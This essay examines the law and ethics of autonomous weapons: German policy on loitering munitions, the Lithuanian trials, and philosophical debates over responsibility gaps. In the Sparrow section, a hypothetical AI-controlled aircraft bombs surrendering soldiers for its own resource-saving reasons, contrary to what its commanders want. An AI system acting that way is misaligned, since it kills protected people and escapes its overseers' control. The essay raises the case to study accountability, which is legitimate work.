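The army chose an easy example. An advancing armoured force carries military sensors, and the drones only mark the vehicles, so a person can still decide whether to fire on each one. But many civilian cars now carry cameras and radar too. If families were fleeing along the same road, drones built to destroy sensors might attack their cars, and hundreds of drones could do so before anyone issued the recall command.

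The effects of a swarm are also harder to foresee, as the ICRC warns. If the drones share what they detect, one that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may pass the error to all the others, so a low error rate for a single drone is a poor guide to the worst harm the swarm could do.

The limits on target, area and time also apply to swarms, but they work differently. If every drone must have its own identified target, the number of targets caps the number of strikes. If the drones are given only a category of target, the three limits don't cap the number of strikes, and a permissive reading of the lost-link conditions would also need the cap on engagements that some delegations defended in September.

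The AfD also asked the government about swarms. The party assumed that significant human control over them would no longer be possible, and worried that Germany's defences would suffer. The government replied that it saw no such danger and that the armed forces always use AI within the law and their rules of engagement. It did not explain how a person would control a swarm.

### Can software lawfully choose the target today?

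Monroy (2026), in *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law*, reports that the researchers regard identifying and selecting targets as critical functions that currently cannot operate lawfully without human intervention. In their view, deciding how a person or an object becomes a legitimate target takes "a contextual understanding" that algorithms cannot provide. The paper's conclusion, that the law does not specify where a person must take part, sounds much less strict.

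The word "currently" removes most of the contradiction between the conclusion and the stricter passage. The conclusion describes the law of war, which can leave open what role a human must play. The stricter passage applies that law to today's software, which is too poor to comply without a person. Similarly, a law that requires drivers to see well enough need not mention glasses, but a short-sighted driver must still wear them.

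It is still unclear which targets the stricter passage covers. It makes more sense for targets whose status depends on circumstances, such as people, trucks and buildings. It can hardly apply to a warship's missile defences, because recognising an incoming missile takes little contextual understanding. Tanks fall somewhere between these two cases.

"Human intervention" is also ambiguous. It could mean only choosing the type of target, the area and the hours beforehand, in which case the passage forbids very little. It could also require somebody to confirm each target, which would rule out a munition that searches alone for armoured vehicles. The strict lost-link conditions suggest a reading between these two, in which a person identifies the particular target and the weapon may then complete the attack alone. This reading would reconcile everything except the sentence about attack options.

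Monroy's exact wording may not reliably reflect the paper's own conclusions. Monroy also attributes to the paper the statement that less human interaction may be needed in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, but the same sentence appears in the German defence ministry's AI concept. The Bundestag paper has a section on the ministry's guidelines, so the researchers were probably describing the ministry's position rather than stating their own.

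Even if the two statements are consistent, the strict requirement lasts only as long as the technology is inadequate, and somebody has to decide when that has changed. Each state reviews its own weapons, so a government could accept everything in the paper and still announce next year that its new software can assess context well enough for the requirement to no longer apply.

### Lithuania and the two readings

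The paper became public while the German army's 45th Armoured Brigade was testing about 100 loitering munitions in Lithuania. According to Monroy, the exercise, Freedom Shield II, took place at the Rūdninkai training area, south of Vilnius and 20 kilometres from Belarus. The brigade used two models, the Virtus from Stark and the HX-2 from Helsing, with plaster instead of explosives. Reconnaissance drones supplied the target data, and the munitions circled before diving onto tanks. Germany is buying such weapons in large numbers.

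*Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei Bundeswehr-Kamikazedrohnen* (2026), a news report from the same day, said that the research service saw considerable legal questions about the army's AI-assisted "kamikaze drones". Monroy went further, writing in the headline that the experts called autonomous functions "incompatible". Wiegold wrote in the headline that kamikaze drones were not the problem.

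Wiegold notes that the paper covers autonomous weapons in general and does not assess loitering munitions specifically. He writes that a person has so far supervised how the German munitions acquire and assign targets, although software does much of the work and the operator only confirms it. If jamming cuts the link, the weapon makes its final approach on its own. Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich, who at times took part in the Geneva talks as an expert, concludes from the passage on lost links that correct use of these munitions raises no control problem. Wiegold discloses that he and Sauer present a podcast together.

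The HX-2 can reportedly recognise and attack targets after losing its connection, and Stark describes the Virtus as designed for autonomous operation with AI target recognition. Monroy asks whether anyone is still in control if a soldier programs a target and the munition then circles for hours until it finds a tank whose shape, heat or sound matches a database. Gohlke told the newspaper nd that anyone who buys drones able to attack without a radio link "knowingly accepts breaches of international law".

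Wiegold's reading is closer to the paper. Monroy's headline is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, which the article reports, that autonomous functions are not unlawful in themselves. Gohlke's statement also goes beyond the paper, because the researchers expressly consider attacks without a link possible under certain conditions.

But Sauer's verdict holds only if the weapon is used correctly, and the dispute is about what correct use means. If the operator has marked a tank and the HX-2 only follows that tank after the link fails, the paper gives little reason to object. If the munition searches for another tank, it needs at least the small area, short time and prior knowledge that the researchers describe. Monroy admits that it is unclear how independently these weapons act in combat. Outsiders could not tell from the trials, because a munition diving onto a tank on a training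 range looks the same whether a person or the software chose the target.

### Control without interaction

The army's internal rules give some idea of what it would consider correct use. The defence ministry (BMVg) put a new AI concept into force on 9 April 2026. The public version, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), distinguishes human control from human interaction. It states that human interaction in selecting and attacking targets should happen whenever possible, but that not every use of a weapon requires it. The amount of interaction depends on the operation, and may be lower in the air or at sea than in a town.

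The distinction is reasonable. A person who sets a machine's task and limits can control it without touching it again, as the captain does with a ship's missile defences. The distinction also fits the researchers' view that the law does not prescribe a particular human step. But "control" then has to be defined in some other way.

The ministry explains what human control requires through a list that Germany and France proposed together. People must, among other things, be properly trained, understand how the weapon works and interacts with its surroundings, and be able to evaluate and observe its reliability. They must set a precise framework for each mission, including its objective, types of target, duration and area. Testing and certification must make the weapon reliable and predictable. People also remain responsible for the decision to use it and for any violations, within a responsible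 chain of command.

Four of the researchers' five criteria have a fairly clear counterpart in this list, although the monitoring concerns the weapon's reliability and not necessarily each attack. The fifth, effective intervention, has no counterpart. The list is not exhaustive, so the ministry has not ruled intervention out, but the omission is consistent with a policy that puts most of human control before launch. Such a policy would let an army use a weapon that nobody can recall if the preparation was good enough.

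Elsewhere the concept sounds more restrictive. On the page before it distinguishes control from interaction, the ministry states as a central principle that people keep control over critical decisions, and describes AI as a tool that supports decisions but does not make them. A munition that selects which tank to attack is hard to describe as a supporting tool. The passage can be reconciled with such a munition if the launch counts as the critical decision, but a reader who saw only that page would probably expect a person to choose the target.

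*Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026) includes two examples from the ministry. In one, a ship's defence system attacks incoming missiles, drones or attack boats on its own after a person has released it. Missiles are the familiar case, but boats are more difficult because they have crews, and an attack boat may resemble a fishing boat or carry people who are trying to surrender. A speed threshold that safely separates missiles from civilian traffic may not do the same for attack boats.

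The other example is suppressive fire, which forces enemy soldiers to take cover so that they cannot shoot. The ministry thinks a weapon could provide it without further human interaction during a rescue of isolated soldiers. If a commander picks out a trench and the machine only keeps firing at it, a person has selected the target. If the machine chooses positions by detecting where shots come from, it is selecting targets itself, and these are positions on land with people in them. It might fire at a farmhouse because one soldier is shooting from the roof, without detecting who is in the cellar. The urgency of a rescue is a good reason to act quickly, but it does not make it easier to judge whether to fire at the farmhouse.

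The ministry did not specify which steps of an attack a person must decide. Its spokesperson told Eckert that it could not say in general what human control means in concrete terms. According to the concept, there is still no common international understanding of how to put such control into practice.

### How far has Germany moved?

Three German coalition agreements in a row rejected weapons outside human authority, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats. In 2020 the government told parliament that a person must continue to decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon, "with its limits and conditions". In particular, people had to keep both the decision to use lethal force and the responsibility for it. Eckert sees the new concept as a wider understanding of human control than this.

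The wording has changed less than the examples. The ministry still states that the decision to use military force remains with people. The 2020 answer also referred to the use of a weapon as a whole, which could already have meant a decision to launch within set limits. But a reader at the time would not have expected a machine to lay down suppressive fire by itself. So the government has at least made explicit a reading that its earlier language allowed. In the Geneva talks, Germany also asked for more room for autonomous functions.

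Germany's official definition makes the old promise easy to keep. A footnote in the BMVg concept defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one intended primarily to use lethal force against people alone. The weapon must also perceive, assess, decide, evaluate and learn without any human influence or control. A munition that targets tanks falls outside this definition, however independently it works, because it is not aimed solely at people. A munition that targets soldiers also falls outside it if engineers fixed its software before launch, because it does not learn. It is hard to think of a weapon that meets every part of the definition and that any army would want.

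In its answer of April 2026, the German government distinguishes automated functions, autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It rejects only the last of these and supports an international ban on them, but wants rules for weapons with autonomous functions under human control. A minister can therefore truthfully oppose "lethal autonomous weapons" while the army buys munitions that might meet the Bundestag paper's definition of the term. Some of the public confusion probably arises because the two sides use the same term for very different weapons.

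### Marxsen and the constitution

The German government regards the legal position as settled. The Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026) reported on 16 November that, in the government's view, international and constitutional law place the same demands on armed unmanned systems as on any other weapon. A day later, the legal scholar Marxsen (2026) wrote in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that AI in weapons raises fundamental, unresolved questions.

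Both can be right, because the same rules may apply to every weapon even if it is unclear how they apply to a new one. Marxsen thinks much of the uncertainty comes from the idea of "relevant human control", which needs a more precise definition, and therefore wants Germany to work hard for international regulation. The Left Party group made a similar demand that month in a motion calling for a binding ban and binding rules, according to the Bundestag's *Linke fordert Verbot und Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026).

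The Bundestag researchers conclude that existing law leaves the human role open. A defence ministry may welcome this as flexibility, while Marxsen sees the lack of clear limits as a reason to write some. A government could adopt both positions by following existing law now and negotiating stricter law for later, but it would then be buying weapons that its own diplomats might have to restrict.

Marxsen also considers what the German constitution requires. In *Völkerrechtliche, verfassungsrechtliche und ethische Bewertung einer möglichen Bewaffnung ferngeführter, unbemannter Luftfahrzeugsysteme*, an earlier statement to a parliamentary hearing, Marxsen found no general prohibition on acquiring or using armed drones. But that statement covered only drones that people steer and expressly excluded automated weapons, so the government cannot simply apply its conclusion to a munition that selects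 its own target.

The German constitution makes the general rules of international law part of German law, so an attack that violates international law may violate domestic law too. Article 1 also obliges every part of the state to respect human dignity. The objection that a machine treats its victim merely as data is mostly an ethical argument in Geneva, but Article 1 might make it a legal one in Germany. It would face the same difficulties there, and what the constitution requires towards enemy soldiers on a foreign battlefield is also disputed.

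Parliament has a more direct means of influence, which does not require the consent of the other 127 parties to the CCW. The Bundesregierung answer confirms that the armed forces need a Bundestag mandate for each armed deployment, in which parliament sets the framework for the deployment. Members could use the mandate to require an operator to identify every target before a munition flies on without a link, or to limit the area in which the munition may search.

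## The argument that a machine cannot be held accountable

Even with limits on where it may search, a munition can kill the wrong people, and someone has to answer for those deaths. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, published on the technology site The Next Web, Stanciuc (2026) reported the end of the Review Conference. The rest of the headline was about the UN putting off rules on killer robots, so a reader could easily take the quotation for the UN's position.

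The speaker was Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC who, according to the organisation, has served as a reservist officer in the Australian Army. NPR's *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) had quoted her two days earlier. Hinds had just said that the commander remains responsible for making sure that force is lawful, and "remains accountable". She then added that you cannot hold a machine accountable "for a violation of the law", words the headline left out. She meant that an officer answers for an unlawful attack even if a machine carried it out. She did object to leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm, but on ethical grounds, like the ICRC's dignity argument, and she thought better technology could not remove that objection.

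Human Rights Watch (2016) used almost the same sentence to reach the opposite conclusion. It told diplomats in Geneva that nobody can punish a machine, and that operators, programmers and manufacturers would usually escape liability too. It made an exception for people who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime, but thought it more likely that the weapon would act unlawfully in a way nobody expected.

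The CCW's version of this argument is one of its eleven guiding principles of 2019. As reproduced by Article 36 (2019), the principle is that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should consider this across the weapon's whole life cycle, so it also covers the people who design and buy the weapon. A separate principle requires accountability under international law for developing, deploying and using the weapons. According to Article 36, the experts had drafted nearly all of this by the end of 2018. A working paper published by the United Nations (2022) reaffirmed it.

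Governments with very different aims could agree to the principle because "must" is ambiguous. It could mean that people stay responsible whatever weapon they use, in which case states don't have to do anything new. Or it could mean that states may use only weapons for which a person can still fairly be held responsible.

### The argument in steps

The full argument goes as follows.

1. Killing in war is permissible only if someone can answer for wrongful deaths.
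2. A machine cannot answer for them.
3. If a weapon is autonomous enough, no person can fairly answer for what it does either.
4. So armies must not use such weapons, or people must keep enough control over them to be able to answer.

Hinds agrees that a machine cannot be held accountable, but she thinks the commander is accountable. Anyone who argues for a ban because machines cannot be held accountable therefore has to show that she is wrong about the commander.

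### Matthias and the learning machine

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is the best-known attempt to show that no person can be held responsible for what some machines do. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

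A machine that keeps learning while in use disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and chooses its route accordingly. It drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can say the algorithm was sound and the rover relied on data it had collected on Mars. In his more ordinary example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its manufacturer cannot treat each one as a defect.

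Matthias used the term *responsibility gap* for the growing class of cases in which nobody has enough control to be responsible. He thought society would have to either accept the gap or give up learning machines, and that giving them up was unrealistic. Almost two decades later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution.

The argument applies less well to most autonomous weapons than to the rover, because engineers can freeze a munition's software before launch. But in SafeGround's *Stay In Command ICRC Perspective* (2025), an ICRC speaker attributes the unpredictability to the user not knowing the specific target, which is true of all autonomous weapons. The user's control is therefore incomplete even if the weapon's software never changes.

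Matthias also accepted that some losses are nobody's fault. In a simpler version of the rover example, a technician steers the rover by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. The argument against autonomous weapons therefore needs a further reason why it is intolerable for people to be killed with nobody responsible, when losing a rover that way is tolerable.

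### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) makes this argument in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft controlled by sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine knows that they want to surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

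The programmer might be responsible when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target. But if the manufacturer warned buyers that this could happen, the buyers accepted that risk. An autonomous machine can also, by definition, make choices that its programmers did not predict. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, just as an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he thinks that if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer.

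The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. We could lock it up, dock its wages or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move us to pity. A machine that could suffer like this would have the moral standing of a person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

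According to Sparrow, an army that uses such machines must therefore treat somebody unfairly, either by holding nobody responsible for the victims' deaths or by punishing an officer for something the officer did not control. He thinks we owe even our enemies somebody who accepts responsibility for killing them, since otherwise we treat them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. War crimes would also be impossible to prosecute without identifiable culprits.

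The argument is narrower than many who use it assume. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war, and objects only to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He regards the autonomous weapons of his day as similar to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A munition that mistakes a tractor for a howitzer has misclassified an object. It has not weighed reasons for killing, as Sparrow's imagined aircraft did, so by his standard the officer who launched it could be responsible. Robillard (2018) goes further in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, arguing that it is incoherent to picture a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them.

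### Could the machine answer after all?

Few people dispute that present-day weapons cannot be held accountable, but some philosophers doubt that this is true of every machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* addresses the objection that there would be nobody suitable to punish. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) reports that Christian List would treat some AI systems like group agents, such as companies, and give them a form of moral and legal responsibility.

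The comparison with companies does show that some kinds of accountability do not require suffering. A company feels no pain when a court fines it, but the fine has an effect because the company has money to lose and managers who want to keep it. A loitering munition has neither, and the attack destroys it. Until a weapon has something to lose, declaring it responsible would mainly help the people who launched it.

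### Must someone be to blame for every wrongful death?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that a weapon can be permissible even if it sometimes kills civilians without anyone being to blame. They compare such deaths to a bridge collapse. The driver is to blame if the bridge was marked for five tons and collapsed under a seven-ton truck, and the builder is to blame if it collapsed because the concrete contained too much sand. But if the cause was a flood so severe that engineers expect one only every 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because making the bridge strong enough to withstand it would have used money that was better spent elsewhere.

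Simpson and Müller use the term *tolerance level* for the degree of reliability that a device ought to have. Engineers would have to build an autonomous weapon to that standard, commanders would have to use it only in the specified conditions, and public authorities would have to regulate its design and manufacture. Anyone who neglected these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone fulfilled them and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame, provided the standard permitted some failures.

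An army that replaces its soldiers with machines protects those soldiers, and the objection is that it does so by shifting risk onto the enemy's civilians. Simpson and Müller discuss this objection using a numerical example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy would reduce the expected deaths to 11, but only by raising the risk for a million of those people to 1 in 100,000, five times what it was. That seems unfair to the million, even though far fewer people would die overall. Another policy would remove the risk for ten million people and halve it for the other ten million, to 1 in a million. About ten people would still die, all from the second group, but everybody would be safer than before.

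Autonomous weapons could resemble this fairer policy, because the enemy's civilians already face a risk from human soldiers. Simpson and Müller would allow the weapons if they lowered that risk and if their makers kept it as low as the technology permits. If the weapons increased the risk, using them would be wrong.

This seems right, but a lower error rate isn't enough to meet the condition, which concerns civilians' total risk and so also depends on the number of attacks. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill someone in 1 of every 100 attacks and machines do so in 1 of every 200. If the machines are cheap enough for an army to attack three times as often, 1,000 attacks with 10 wrongful killings become 3,000 attacks with 15, and civilians are in more danger even though the error rate has halved.

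The bridge also has an inspector who works for the public that crosses it. A weapon's inspector works for the government that wants to use it, and the people it might kill have no say in the standard or the test. An army could set a lenient standard, meet it, and truthfully report that nobody had broken the rules. But whoever set the standard would still be to blame.

### What the commander controls

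Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that the commander has enough of it. He uses a demanding definition, under which a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if the commander gave a particular order and would not happen otherwise.

By this definition, a commander who sends a reliable autonomous aircraft to bomb one particular compound controls the bombing. A commander who sends it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs one particular truck, because it might have bombed another truck or nothing if the situation had differed slightly. But this commander does control the *risk* that it will bomb something, because there is no such risk unless the commander sends it. Himmelreich thinks this is enough for the commander to be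 responsible for taking the risk, though not for the particular strike.

Himmelreich's first comparison is with a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer controlled whether a captive died but not which one, and that is obviously no excuse. The killer's bad intentions might explain this reaction, so Himmelreich adds a case without any. The head of a mountain rescue service sends rangers to save an injured climber, and everyone knows the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The head of the service may have made the right decision, but still has to explain it to the families and perhaps apologise.

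Similarly, a commander who releases a munition to search a hundred square kilometres for howitzers cannot escape responsibility by saying that they did not choose to strike a howitzer parked beside a school. They accepted the chance that one would be there, and can explain why.

However, anyone who is free not to launch a weapon has control over the risk, even if they know nothing about the weapon. Himmelreich acknowledges that responsibility also depends on what people know, and that a commander might not know enough. For example, the manufacturer may have concealed that a munition confuses ambulances with troop carriers. Ignorance might therefore still create a responsibility gap, even though Himmelreich has shown that lack of control does not.

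The ignorance is often someone's fault. The manufacturer is to blame if it concealed the defect, and senior officers or the ministry are to blame if the army had the test results but did not train its officers to understand them. *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke, 2013) argues that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem because it already distributes responsibility among people at different levels.

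Sparrow compared autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who can act independently of their commanders but are too young to be fully responsible. He thought nobody might be responsible for the people they kill. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings these children committed. They argue that giving a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it is negligent, just as it is negligent to give a learner driver the car keys and stay at home.

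A clearly unreliable weapon does not create a responsibility gap, because launching it is reckless. The gap is more likely with a weapon that is reliable enough for a careful commander to use but occasionally kills a civilian. Artillery and guided missiles already cause deaths of this kind, and most people do not conclude that every use of them is wrong.

### Blame, explanation and compensation

Part of the disagreement arises because "accountable" can mean several things. Danaher cites a European Commission report on driverless cars that distinguishes a *culpability gap* (there is nobody to blame), an *accountability gap* (nobody can give a public account of what happened) and a *compensation gap* (nobody pays for the harm). Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) also separate several gaps, including a failure to take active responsibility beforehand. Himmelreich instead links accountability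 to blame and calls the duty to explain oneself *answerability*.

The differences matter when a weapon kills somebody even though everyone was careful. Suppose a trained commander launches a well-tested munition over almost empty farmland. It correctly identifies a howitzer and destroys it, but the explosion also kills a family hiding in a ditch next to it. There may be nobody to blame, but the commander can still explain why they launched the munition, what they knew about the area and why they set the limits they did. The state can also compensate the surviving relatives without admitting fault. Simpson and Müller think the maker of an anti-malarial drug may similarly owe compensation to the rare patient who hallucinates, even if selling the drug was right.

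An explanation from the commander would satisfy much of what Sparrow demands. The relatives would learn who made the decision and why, and someone would have taken the deaths seriously. They would not get a culprit, but they might not get one after a careful artillery strike either.

A commander may be able to explain the launch but not why the software mistook a tractor for a howitzer. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter published by a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, replies that human decisions in war have always been opaque too, because fear, faulty memory and lack of time affect them. It adds that AI systems can record the information they used and the options they rejected, which gives investigators evidence for holding a commander to account. In its view, the ethical problem is that the machine may not be predictable enough.

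Such records would help most with decision-support systems and weapons that return to base. A loitering munition destroys its own records when it explodes, unless it has already transmitted them, which jamming may prevent. Even a log that survived might show that the software identified a howitzer with 94 percent confidence, but not why. The most useful evidence would often be about who authorised the launch, with what limits, and after seeing which test results. Himmelreich thinks the commander must answer for that decision to launch.

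Philosophers still disagree about whether anything important is missing when nobody is to blame. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides them into those who doubt that the gaps exist, those who think they exist but are not very concerned, and those who think we should worry. Daniel Tigard, whose view Danaher summarises, is a doubter who argues that if no person or machine is a suitable target for blame, the demand for somebody to blame was unfounded. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think much of the dispute repeats an older one about how much reactions such as resentment and gratitude matter. This suggests that better data about weapons will not settle the dispute on its own.

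### Are some gaps worth having?

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that we should sometimes welcome them, because they can help with tragic choices, in which a person must sacrifice one moral obligation to meet another. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose correctly and still feel that they have failed the other. People sometimes cope by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, or they accept the burden and suffer for it. They can also delegate the choice to somebody else, but then that person suffers instead. A machine would not suffer, so delegating the choice to it could reduce the suffering, provided we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

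Commanders also face tragic choices. A commander who knows that a mortar on the roof of an occupied apartment block is about to kill their troops must decide whether to bomb it, and may regret either decision for life. The wish to spare commanders this regret has something humane in it.

The doctor, however, has a duty to care for both patients and no reason to favour either, whereas the commander is fighting for one side and the families in the block are usually on the other. The commander's reluctance to kill them is one of their few protections. It may lead the commander to wait until the mortar crew comes down, or to look for a smaller bomb. Danaher stresses that delegation to machines is only sometimes desirable, and reports the common worry that people will use machines to evade their duties. In war, that worry seems to outweigh the benefit of delegating. Delegation would also not remove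 the tragic choice entirely, because somebody would still have to decide whether to release the weapon over the town.

### How to make a scapegoat

People may still want to punish someone when nobody deserves blame. Himmelreich mentions the term *retribution gap* for this. An army under public pressure can close the gap by picking someone to punish, usually a junior person. Hawley thought the reprimand issued after the Patriot shot down the F-18 in 2003 was unfair, and it may have been an attempt to do this.

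Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose avoiding the gap by having a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. They call this a "blank check". One advantage is that the person would be senior and would have knowingly agreed to the arrangement, unlike a junior officer who discovers after an attack that it was their fault. A general who had accepted responsibility would probably also take more interest in the machines' test results.

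Consenting to take the blame does not make someone guilty, though. Courts do not let a volunteer serve a murderer's sentence. A general who accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does can take on the duties to explain, apologise, resign and see that victims receive compensation. But if the general did everything possible to prevent a wrongful killing, imprisoning them for it would still be unjust.

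The proposal therefore works for explanation and compensation but not for blame. Blame depends on whether the person could have prevented the death by doing their job properly. An officer who approves each target in a few seconds, without knowing why the software proposed it, often could not have. They could perhaps have refused the job, and they may deserve some blame for continuing if they knew how careless the process was. But the person who decided that a few seconds were enough could have prevented the deaths much more easily.

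Sparrow foresaw this difficulty when he asked whether a pilot is still responsible for attacking the wrong target if the cockpit computer has misidentified it, so he did not think that giving a person the last word solves the problem. In *Autonome Waffensysteme*, a report by the Bundestag's technology assessment office, Grünwald and Kehl (2020) similarly find that whether a human pulled the trigger is far too crude a criterion for settling who is responsible when people work with increasingly intelligent machines. The last person to press a button is a convenient scapegoat because they are the easiest to identify.

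### A ban, a duty of control or a name on a form

The claim that a machine cannot be held accountable supports almost nothing by itself. A rifle cannot be held accountable either, and that has never been an argument for banning rifles. To reach any conclusion about autonomous weapons, one must also show that they make it harder to hold *people* accountable.

The argument would support a general ban only if autonomous weapons as a class left nobody accountable, and they do not. A captain who switches on a ship's missile defences in an empty sea, for example, understands the risk and can answer for it. The argument is stronger against weapons whose effects nobody can predict, which the ICRC wants to ban. But people who knowingly launch such a weapon are to blame for what it does, so the better reason to ban it is that it is likely to kill people unlawfully. Only a machine like Sparrow's imagined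 aircraft, which usually behaves well but sometimes kills prisoners for reasons of its own, would create an accountability gap that might justify a ban.

At the other extreme, a government could argue that it only has to name a responsible person for each weapon. Hinds's remark, taken alone, is compatible with this, as is the 2019 principle on its weaker reading. Such a duty would be useful, since investigators would know where to start and victims would know whom to ask. But an army could comply by naming the officer who approves targets in seconds, which wouldn't make any attack more careful.

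The argument best supports a duty of control. If somebody must answer for wrongful deaths, and it is unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, then states must ensure that whoever answers for the deaths could have foreseen and prevented them. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use the argument this way, treating the accountability gap as one of three reasons for human control, along with the law of war and human dignity. They use these reasons to distinguish meaningful control from perfunctory control.

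The accountability argument requires less human control than many campaigners want. If Himmelreich is right, a commander can answer for a launch without choosing each target, provided they understood the risk and were free to refuse it. Anyone who wants a human decision behind every strike needs a different argument, such as the one from dignity. But accountability still requires more than naming a responsible commander. The commander would have to see how often the munition mistook tractors for howitzers in tests, and be able to shrink the search area or cancel the launch without ruining their career.

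## Who answers in law for a wrongful autonomous attack

A court would decide whether a particular person committed a particular crime or a state broke a particular rule, not whether a commander can fairly be held responsible for launching a weapon. A hypothetical case shows how these questions work.

During a war between two states, a commander orders the release of a loitering munition against truck-mounted rocket launchers in a square of thinly populated farmland, five kilometres on each side, for one hour. An operator enters these limits and launches it. After twenty minutes, jamming cuts the data link, and the munition keeps searching, as its designers intended. It classifies a civilian lorry loaded with irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher and dives, killing the driver and three farm workers. The munition had passed its legal review, and the manual allowed this use. In tests it had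 mistaken one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a military vehicle, but nobody had noticed that long pipes could cause this error.

Two bodies of law apply, according to a study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022). Criminal law can punish individuals for war crimes, and the law of state responsibility can make a state repair the harm it wrongfully caused. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* agrees that a weapon's autonomy exempts neither individuals nor states from responsibility, but doubts that anyone can enforce this in practice. In a post published by the ICRC (2023), the SIPRI researchers complained that the expert group had recognised both bodies of law but discussed their application to autonomous weapons only superficially.

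### The operator

A war crime has a material element (what the person did) and a mental element (what the person intended or knew). The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects.

Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike* examines theories that treat the strike as the weapon's own act. Under such a theory, a prosecutor might struggle to identify a criminal act by the operator. The simpler view is that the operator attacked by launching the munition, just as someone attacks by firing a missile that later steers itself.

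The prosecution would still fail on the mental element. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The operator meant to destroy a rocket launcher. If the munition was likely to examine ten civilian lorries, there was about a 1 percent chance that it would mistake at least one for a launcher, so the operator was not aware that such a mistake would occur in the ordinary course of events. If the operator had deliberately set the munition to hunt farm lorries, the crime would be clear, and the weapon's autonomy would be no defence.

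Suppose instead that the link had held, and the operator saw the pipes in time to abort but did nothing. This is morally close to firing at the lorry, but its legal status is less certain because the Rome Statute's drafters could not agree on a general rule about failures to act. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks, does require states to repress serious violations that result from failing to act when there was a duty to act. The question does not arise in the original case, because losing the link left the operator no chance to save the four people.

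### The commander, and the dispute over recklessness

Ordering a war crime is itself a crime under the Rome Statute, so the commander can be liable even if somebody else pressed the button. But a conviction also requires proof that the commander had a guilty mind. On the original facts, the commander accepted a small risk that the army had measured and approved, which is not a war crime.

The law is much less clear when the risk is large. *Recklessness* means foreseeing that one's conduct may cause a forbidden result and unjustifiably taking the risk. Many European legal systems use a related concept, *dolus eventualis*, for a person who foresees the result and accepts it or is indifferent to it. *Negligence* means failing to foresee what one should have foreseen.

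Additional Protocol I punishes unlawful attacks committed "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted this to include recklessness but not negligence. The Rome Statute is probably stricter. Article 30 does not mention recklessness, and knowing that a result *may* occur is not the same as being aware that it *will*. Bo and colleagues report that many scholars therefore conclude that recklessness is not enough. Other scholars point out that the crime of attacking civilians has its own word, "intentionally", which might be broader than Article 30 and cover dolus eventualis.

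The dispute matters more for autonomous weapons than for rifles, because a commander who releases a munition to search an area knows only how likely it is to hit a civilian. A soldier who shoots a farmer usually either knew that he was a farmer or made a mistake.

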